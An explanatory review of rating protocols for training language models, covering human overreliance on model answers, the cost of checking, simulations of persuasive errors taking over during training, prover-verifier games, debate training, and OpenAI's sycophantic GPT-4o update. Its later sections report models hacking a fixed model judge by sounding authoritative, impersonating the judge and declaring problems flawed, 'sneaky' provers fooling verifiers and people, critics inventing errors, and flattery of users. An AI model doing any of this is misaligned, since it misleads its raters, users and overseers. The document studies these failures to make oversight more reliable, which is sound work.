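| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model clearly did better than either the model or people alone. But the result for each task comes from only four people, who learned the correct answer after every question. Bowman and colleagues hired five people for each task and excluded the one who did far better than the rest without help, because they wanted to study people who knew less than the model.

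Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found another possible explanation for the gain, which is that participants answered by themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise adopted the model's. Participants sent the model fewer messages on exam questions they got right (4.5 on average) than on those they got wrong (5.6), and they were most accurate when they sent none.

That strategy alone could produce the whole gain. If people who score 57.2% on four-option questions know some answers and guess the rest, they know about 43%. If they adopt the model's answer on the other 57%, and it is right 57.2% of the time, their accuracy would be 75.6%, almost exactly what Bowman and colleagues observed. This estimate may be too high, because questions that people can't answer are probably harder for the model too. Hard questions also tend to produce long conversations, so the message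 counts don't prove that people deferred. But people could achieve this result without any skill at catching the model's errors, and a rater who follows this strategy accepts every wrong answer on subjects they don't know.

On the story questions, the number of messages had no clear relationship with accuracy. Participants asked the model for quotations or distinctive words and then searched the story for them. This saved them reading time and let them check the model's claims against the text.

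Even so, access to the model made people overconfident. On exam questions, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%. When the group's combined vote reached 99% confidence, the highest the scale allowed, it was right 81% of the time.

### What experts miss

Answering a question correctly is different from catching an error in someone else's answer, so expertise may not bring raters the large benefit that published estimates for experts suggest. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. They flagged 44% of the errors and 10% of the correct ratings. If an unflagged rating counts as accepted, true acceptance was 90% and false acceptance was 56%.

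The experts also often noticed a problem without acting on it. They revised 21% of their own ratings where the AI's output contained a planted error and 17% where it was correct. A developer who recorded only the final ratings would have missed much of what the experts noticed.

Omissions are especially hard to catch because an answer that leaves something out may contain no false statement for an expert to notice. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) manipulated a medical model so that it left out a sign of disease. Two physicians who read the answers flagged almost none of them.

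Experts also take some things on trust. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering* (2026) describes ten researchers who tested a system that answers questions about scientific papers. All of them compared its answers with the papers, but only one set out to check whether its citations were correct. Similarly, experienced programmers reviewing code missed many of the bugs that CriticGPT caught.

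None of these studies had experts and non-experts judge the same outputs, so they can't show how much false acceptance expertise prevents. The main study by Recchia and colleagues did include a few professionals, and neither medical nor legal experience significantly affected the results. But the analysis pooled all 48 questions, so a surgeon's verdicts on contract law and Lojban counted along with those on surgery. The result is therefore weak evidence about experts working in their own field. Experience didn't seem to protect people outside their field, which matters because AI can also lead experts to take on work in fields they don't know, as *Managing Verification Debt* warns. So a developer should match experts to questions by speciality, not just by qualification.

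### Making checks cheaper

Very short time limits make the problem worse. *Offloading Score* (2026) cites seven studies as evidence that people rely more on outside tools under time pressure. But removing the limit doesn't guarantee that people will check, because checking still takes effort.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) varied that effort directly. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, and an AI that was right 80% of the time suggested one. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route highlighted. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

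The highlighted route made no clear difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes. It reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which were hard to solve unaided, because following a line is much easier than searching a 50-by-50 grid. Written directions ("left, up, right") had no such benefit, since people had to trace them step by step. In another version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion. People also relied less on wrong suggestions when solving a maze correctly earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

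Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. This would explain why explanations helped in only some of the earlier experiments. But in the mazes, every wrong explanation contained a visible error, and training a model to win approval does not reward it for making errors visible. The blue line also required software that could already detect the mistake.

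*Counting the Bandages* (2026) models the same choice mathematically and finds that people check less when they expect fewer errors. A simple version shows what this means for rating. Suppose a share *q* of answers is wrong, and *t* minutes of checking leave a share e^(−*t*/τ) of the errors undetected, where τ measures how slowly checking works. If a minute costs *w* and accepting a wrong answer costs *L*, the best checking time minimises

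*wt* + *Lq*e^(−*t*/τ).

If the rater stops then, the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted is *w*τ/*L*, which doesn't depend on *q*. If a minute costs $0.50, τ is 10 minutes and a mistake costs $50, then 10% of all answers are undetected errors. When 40% of answers are wrong, the rater should check for about 14 minutes and will accept a quarter of the wrong ones. When the model improves and only 20% are wrong, the rater should check for 7 minutes and will accept half of them. The false acceptance rate doubles even though the rater is behaving sensibly. A rater who overestimates the model, expecting 20% of answers to be wrong when 40% are, will also stop after 7 minutes, and 20% of all answers will be undetected errors instead of 10%.

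The developer bears most of the consequences of a mistake, so a rater who earns a fixed fee per answer has reason to stop even earlier. Bonuses for correct verdicts bring the rater's incentives closer to the developer's, but they can also make people deliberate longer without improving their verdicts. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people took more time over their decisions when more was at stake. They also followed wrong AI advice more often, though this was only a trend.

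The benefit of extra time depends on how raters use it. Rereading an explanation can reveal an error only if the rater notices a contradiction, whereas multiplying two proposed factors can show that they are wrong. In the hearsay example, looking up whether the exceptions exist takes as long as comparing their conditions with the facts of the case, but only the comparison can expose the error. A protocol could require raters to write down what they would expect to find if the answer were wrong, and then search for it. Recchia and colleagues did not test such a rule.

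### Replacing a judgment with a test

Some tools let raters check a claim without relying on the model's argument. A program that factorises numbers will show that 3,127 is not prime, however persuasive the model's argument that it is. Running code also provides a direct check, but only on the inputs the rater tries. If a bug affects 5% of inputs, two random tests miss it 90% of the time, and fifty miss it 8% of the time. If the bug appears only when a list is empty, random tests may never find it. An experienced programmer would test the empty list first, so tools and expertise work best together.

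A web search is a good way to check an answer when a reliable page would settle the question, as with a date or the maximum dose of a drug. It is much less useful when the rater has to apply a rule to new facts. Recchia and colleagues tried an automated pipeline that broke answers into separate claims, searched Google for evidence about each, and had a model combine the results. The pipeline was no more accurate than just asking a model.

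Access to tools also doesn't ensure that people use them well. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, but they still relied too much on a chatbot, and some checked its claims by asking it again. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared ways of checking AI answers against a document. People worked faster with selected passages or a language model's help than with the full document. Across all groups, those who trusted the AI more accepted more of its answers (a correlation of 0.57), although everyone saw the same share of correct answers.

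Raters make many judgments that no program can test, such as whether someone should leave their job, whether an essay is moving, or whether a judge will accept a new legal argument. Even for code, someone has to decide whether the tests match what the user wanted, because a program can pass every test and still solve the wrong problem.

### One expert hour or twenty short ratings

Where no test exists, a developer has to decide whose judgment to buy. Suppose an expert charges $100 an hour, spends an hour on each answer, and accepts 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. A non-expert earns $20 an hour, the minimum pay in the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, spends 15 minutes on each answer, and accepts 80% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones. For the $100 that one expert verdict costs, the developer can buy 20 non-expert verdicts on the same answer and accept it if at least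 14 of those raters do.

The result depends on whether the non-expert raters make the same mistakes. In one case, every wrong answer convinces each rater half the time. In the other, half of the wrong answers convince each rater 80% of the time, and the rest do so 20% of the time.

| Who judges the answer | True acceptance | False acceptance, all wrong answers alike | False acceptance, half persuasive |
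|---|---|---|---|
| One non-expert ($5) | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Twenty non-experts ($100) | 91% | 6% | 46% |
| One expert ($100) | 95% | 10% | 10% |

If all wrong answers are alike, the panel is about as good as the expert. If some are persuasive, the panel accepts more than four times as many wrong answers, almost all of them persuasive. The table is based on the assumption that persuasive errors mislead the expert no more than other errors do, which is true only if the expert knows the subject.

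To train a reward model, the developer would usually collect one verdict on each of many answers. $10,000 buys 100 expert verdicts or 2,000 non-expert ones. Under the earlier rule of thumb for single ratings, with discrimination in place of 2*p* − 1, the expert verdicts are worth about 72 perfect labels and the non-expert ones about 180. Non-experts are better value as long as their discrimination is above 0.19.

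Non-experts' discrimination may be too low on specialist questions. It was about 0.20 when people questioned GPT-3.5, and 0.08 when Palod and colleagues showed participants only the answers to exam problems. Careful non-expert work also costs more than $5 per question. Recchia and colleagues paid $17.50 for 20 minutes of research on each question, and at that price non-experts would need a discrimination of 0.36 to match the experts.

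Persuasive errors change the comparison again. In the example, non-experts accept 80% of persuasive wrong answers and 80% of correct ones, so even a million of their verdicts would not train the reward model to score the correct answers higher. It could learn to do that only from the expert's verdicts, which do distinguish the two.

A developer can reduce the expert time needed by having an expert write a reference answer that non-experts use to rate the model's answers. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two raters judged a model's answers to legal questions with access to the official answer and the relevant documents. They agreed closely (a kappa of 0.88), and according to the paper, the task didn't require specialised legal expertise. If a model in training produces twenty answers to the same question, one expert hour and twenty short ratings would cost $200, or $10 per answer instead of $100.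 This works only for questions whose answer an expert can write in advance. For open-ended advice, two good answers may have little in common, and the expert would have to read both.

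## What happens when a model is trained against the protocol

Experiments on rating protocols usually test raters on a fixed set of answers. In training, the answers change because the model produces more of whatever raters accept. An error that was too rare to affect the test can become common, so a protocol that makes raters more accurate at the start can still fail later in training.

### How a rare error takes over

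Suppose 60% of a model's answers are correct, and raters accept 80% of those. Another 38% are plainly wrong, and raters accept 20% of them. The remaining 2% contain a persuasive error, and raters accept 85% of them. Overall, raters judge 78.7% of the answers correctly.

A very simple model of training multiplies each type's share by its acceptance rate, rescales the shares so that they add up to 100%, and repeats. After *n* rounds, each type's share is proportional to

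initial share × (acceptance rate)^*n*.

| Round | Correct | Plainly wrong | Persuasively wrong | Approved by raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 38.0% | 2.0% | 57.3% |
| 1 | 83.8% | 13.3% | 3.0% | 72.2% |
| 4 | 95.7% | 0.2% | 4.1% | 80.1% |
| 30 | 83.0% | 0.0% | 17.0% | 80.9% |
| 56 | 50.2% | 0.0% | 49.8% | 82.5% |
| 100 | 6.5% | 0.0% | 93.5% | 84.7% |

Training works very well for four rounds. After that, correct answers become rarer while approval keeps rising, so a developer who watched only approval would miss the decline.

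The ratio of persuasive errors to correct answers grows by a factor of 85/80 = 1.0625 in every round. Persuasive errors start out 30 times rarer, so they become as common as correct answers after ln 30 / ln 1.0625 ≈ 56 rounds. Starting them at 0.02% instead of 2% would only delay this to about 132 rounds.

If raters accept persuasive errors only 75% of the time, training eventually eliminates these errors. The next table compares this change with other changes a new protocol might bring.

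| Effect of the new protocol | Rater accuracy at the start | Correct answers after 56 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 78.7% | 50% |
| Raters accept 5% of plain errors instead of 20% | 84.4% | 50% |
| Raters accept 75% of persuasive errors instead of 85% | 78.9% | 99.9% |
| Raters accept 75% of persuasive errors and only 70% of correct answers | 72.9% | 39% |

The long-run result of training depends on whether raters accept the most persuasive error more often than a correct answer. Helping raters catch plain errors raises their accuracy by almost 6 points but doesn't change the result. Lowering their acceptance of persuasive errors solves the problem, even though it raises accuracy by only 0.2 points. Making raters more suspicious of everything makes the outcome worse, because it increases the relative advantage of persuasive errors.

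An ordinary test of rater accuracy would almost certainly miss the useful change. A developer would need over 300,000 ratings under each protocol for a difference of 0.2 points to be twice its standard error. If the test included only persuasive errors, about 130 ratings under each protocol would be enough, but the developer would first have to find those errors.

In real training, developers usually penalise a model for moving far from its original version, which has much the same effect as stopping after a limited number of rounds. But a real model can come up with errors that weren't among its original answers.

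The risk also depends on how often the model is right. Approval can't exceed 100%, so the gap between approval and accuracy can't exceed 1 − accuracy. The gap can be at most 5 points for a model that is right 95% of the time, but up to 70 points for one that is right 30% of the time. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, uses a bound of this form to predict when model judges without an answer key are exposed.

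### Training a model to be checkable

One response is to search for the most persuasive errors during training and teach the judge to catch them. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues did this at OpenAI with school arithmetic problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). A large model (the prover) writes solutions, and a smaller model (the verifier) estimates whether each one is correct.

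The researchers set two goals. Completeness means that a helpful prover writes correct solutions and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write, including the most persuasive ones. Neither goal is fully achievable in practice, so they looked for approximations.

Each round of training has two steps. First, the verifier learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, using an answer key and solutions from earlier rounds. Then the prover trains in two roles, earning reward in both for solutions that convince the verifier. The solutions must be correct in the "helpful" role and wrong in the "sneaky" role. The sneaky solutions then help train the verifier in the next round.

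Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues also had people check the solutions under time limits. As training went on, people judged the helpful prover's solutions, which a small model could check, more accurately. They judged the sneaky prover's solutions less accurately, so errors optimised to fool a small model also fooled people more often. A developer who replaces raters with model judges may therefore end up with errors that mislead both the judges and people.

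A model trained only for correctness solved more problems than one trained with the prover–verifier method, but people found its solutions hard to evaluate. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, they made nearly twice as many mistakes on its solutions as on the other model's. Kirchner and colleagues call the accuracy lost by training for legibility a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes training one model for correctness and a second to translate its solutions into a form that is easier to check.

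The method needs answer keys to train the verifier and reward the prover. A developer who has an answer key for every training question hardly needs human ratings of correctness.

### Training debaters to win

Debate doesn't require an answer key. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained one copy of a small model to win debates about short stories and another to win as a consultant. Their judge was GPT-4 Turbo, which they had trained on human verdicts from earlier debates. It could read only the passages that the debaters quoted from the stories.

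Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. Consultancy training didn't make the judge more accurate, but it raised the share of consultants the judge believed from 36% to 50%. Each consultant defended the correct answer half the time, so if accuracy stayed the same, the judge must have become about 14 points more likely to believe a consultant whether the answer was right or wrong.

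The two models also learned to argue differently. The trained debater quoted about twice as many words from the story as it had before training. The consultant quoted 70% fewer, though this drop was barely statistically significant, and repeated itself more. A second model judge, GPT-4o, ranked the versions of the debater almost exactly as the first judge had (a correlation of 0.98), but agreed much less about the versions of the consultant (0.51). The consultant seems to have learned, in part, what persuaded the first judge in particular.

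The debaters' rebuttals added little. The judge was right 77% of the time after debates and 75% of the time after reading two arguments written separately, and one-turn debates worked as well as two-turn ones. Most of debate's advantage seems to come from showing the judge both sides. Arnesen and colleagues assigned each debater a side to defend, so their experiment can't show whether this training would make a model's own answers more correct.

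### Training against a judge that never changes

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested that directly in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model judge provides the reward. They trained a model related to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that stayed fixed throughout training. It voted eight times on whether each final answer was correct, and the model's reward was the share of votes in its favour.

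In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which wrote a short critique for the judge. The critic's reward was one minus the solver's. The researchers used an answer key to measure accuracy, but not to train either version.

Without a critic, the solver's reward rose throughout training, while its accuracy peaked and then fell, much as in the worked example. The judge's verdicts also became less closely related to the truth. The judge hadn't changed, so the solutions must have made its verdicts worse. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The solver had learned to sound authoritative, take shortcuts, declare problems flawed and impersonate the judge.

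With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Model judge | 72.6% |
| Model judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The higher peak is the weaker part of the result. The difference is only about 2 points, based on four training runs with a critic and three without, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics overstate the certainty. They consider the lasting accuracy more important. A developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks and so can't know when to stop training.

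They also tried two other changes that might help a judge. In one, the judge compared two solutions and chose the better one. The model exploited this judge faster than a judge that rated a single solution, which fits the finding by Tripathi and colleagues that assertive rewrites sway model judges more in comparisons. In the other, the solver had to write short numbered steps, and its accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster than without this requirement.

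In another experiment, the researchers used only a fifth of the training problems. The model became much worse at applying the mathematics it had learned to new problems, but what it had learned about convincing the judge transferred much better. This may be because one way of misleading a judge can work on every problem, while each correct solution needs its own mathematics. A persuasive habit could then spread from a few training questions to many others, which the worked example doesn't capture.

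### When the critic exploits the judge

Adding a critic also creates a second player that can sway the judge. In early experiments, the critic wrote long critiques and won on almost every problem. In a blog post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that the solver's accuracy then collapsed. Limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words prevented this, but a short limit can keep the critic from explaining a subtle error.

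Even with the limit, the critic learned to quibble about wording and rarely admitted that a solution was correct. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but training rewarded it more for attacking them. A critic that seems honest when a developer first tests it may therefore behave differently after training.

With a much weaker judge, the critic often invented errors, and the judge accepted them. Letting the solver reply recovered much of the lost accuracy, bringing it close to that of the normal judge with a single critique. With the normal judge, a reply didn't help. Elasky and colleagues found that removing rebuttals changed few verdicts, but they didn't train their debaters. A rebuttal that adds little on a fixed set of answers may still be useful once the critic has learned to invent errors.

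Kenton and colleagues also describe a similar experiment by Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), again with mathematics problems and a weaker model judge. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious critiques. The solver can improve despite such critiques if they reduce the acceptance of correct and wrong solutions equally. For example, if acceptance falls from 80% to 50% for correct solutions and from 60% to 30% for wrong ones, discrimination stays at 0.20 and training still favours correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model in that experiment could solve most of the problems before training, so the two experiments aren't directly comparable.

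Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that the critic's honesty matters little, because a developer keeps only the solver's first answer after training. That is reasonable if the critic is a separate model, but in these experiments one model played both solver and critic, so the model that users would receive had also practised bluffing. Its solutions didn't show the worst habits of the model trained without a critic, but the researchers tested it only on mathematics.

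They also suggest that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find its flaws unless something in the training prevents it. If so, better raters alone would only delay the problem. The evidence for this comes from model judges, and people may have different weaknesses. A person would probably notice if a solution impersonated the judge, but might accept a shortcut that was presented confidently. People may also gain more from a critic than model judges do, as they did from debate in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

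### Selecting answers without training

Training runs are expensive, so a developer may want to look for a protocol's weaknesses before training, for example with best-of-*n* selection. This method generates *n* answers to a question and keeps the one the judge likes best. As *n* grows, it increasingly favours answers the judge overrates, much as the rounds in the worked example do, but it doesn't change the model.

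Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used this method in 2026 to test debate on 28 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the solutions and critiques, and weaker open models judged them. Choosing the judge's favourite solution lowered accuracy on programming problems and formal mathematical proofs but raised it by about 20 points on visual puzzles. Adding a critic reduced the loss on programming and proofs. Adding a rebuttal as well raised accuracy on programming and puzzles but lowered it on proofs, where letting the solver think for longer worked better than debate.

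Selecting the most effective critiques made no clear difference, which suggests that an untrained critic is enough. Kenton and colleagues concluded the opposite, because in their early experiments a critic that didn't learn alongside the solver gave no benefit. The results may differ because picking the best of ten or twenty existing answers applies less optimization pressure than a long training run, in which a solver can learn to get past a critic that never adapts. Arcadia Alignment's sample is also too small to rule out a modest benefit from a better critic.

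A developer could test each protocol on the errors that training is likely to make more common. The model would write a hundred answers to each of a set of questions whose correct answers are known. A reward model trained on human raters' past verdicts would score them, and the developer would keep the highest-scoring wrong answer to each question. New raters would then judge these wrong answers, mixed with correct ones, under each protocol, and the developer would measure how often they accept the wrong ones. This would cost little more than an ordinary test, but it would miss errors that the model hasn't yet learned to make.

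### A flattering update to GPT-4o

Chatbot users also rate answers, usually by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, with no instructions and no need to check anything. In April 2025, OpenAI added these clicks to the reward signals for an update to GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the resulting model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

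OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. An added signal can override the main one even with less than half of the total weight. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.1 points above a flattering one, and user feedback scores the flattering answer 0.3 points higher. The flattering answer gets the higher combined score once user feedback has over a quarter of the total weight.

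OpenAI's testing before the launch didn't prevent the mistake. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it, but their reactions were much the same kind of evidence as the clicks used in training, so a model that had learned to please users should do well on such a test. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' positive response, finished the rollout on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

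This account is OpenAI's own early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI didn't isolate the effect of the clicks. Still, it is a clear case of approval rising as a model's behaviour got worse in a widely used product.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have trained matched models under different human rating protocols and then compared how often they were right. Wen and colleagues measured human verdicts before and after training, but used one protocol for each task. In the studies by Kirchner and by Kenton and their colleagues, models provided the reward. A direct comparison could work as follows:

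1. Researchers choose one starting model and a set of questions. They know the answers, but the raters don't.
2. They randomly assign raters to protocols. Some see only the answer, some also see the model's justification, and some see the justification and a critique.
3. They train a separate reward model on the ratings from each protocol, then train a copy of the starting model against each reward model.
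4. Raters judge the new models' answers under the same protocols, and the researchers repeat the training with these new ratings.
5. After several rounds, the researchers score the final answers with the answer key. New raters also judge them, which gives the true and false acceptance rates.

The repeated ratings matter because a reward model is an imperfect copy of the raters. If a trained model's wrong answers score highly with the reward model but raters reject them, the error is in the reward model, and new ratings can correct it. If raters also accept the wrong answers, the protocol has failed.

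The new raters should also judge each model's answers under every protocol. If a model has learned to write convincing justifications, raters who see only its answers might easily catch its errors. If every group accepts the same errors, switching protocols after training won't reveal them.

A copy trained on the answer key would show how much the model could have improved with perfect ratings. Each protocol also needs several training runs, because two runs under the same protocol can give different results. With 2,000 test questions, the standard error of a model's accuracy is about 1 percentage point, not counting differences between runs. Kenton and colleagues found a gain of only 2 points from adding a critic.

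Three protocols with four runs each make 12 runs. If each run uses 10,000 verdicts, at $3 and three minutes per verdict, the verdicts cost $360,000 and take 6,000 hours in total. Slower protocols would cost more, so the researchers should also compare protocols at the same total cost, with fewer verdicts for the slower ones.

The main difficulty, as with check items, is finding questions that have known answers but are hard for raters to check. If raters can check the answers easily, every protocol will look safe. The researchers would also need some questions that the starting model often gets wrong, because a model that is nearly always right makes few errors that training could make more persuasive.
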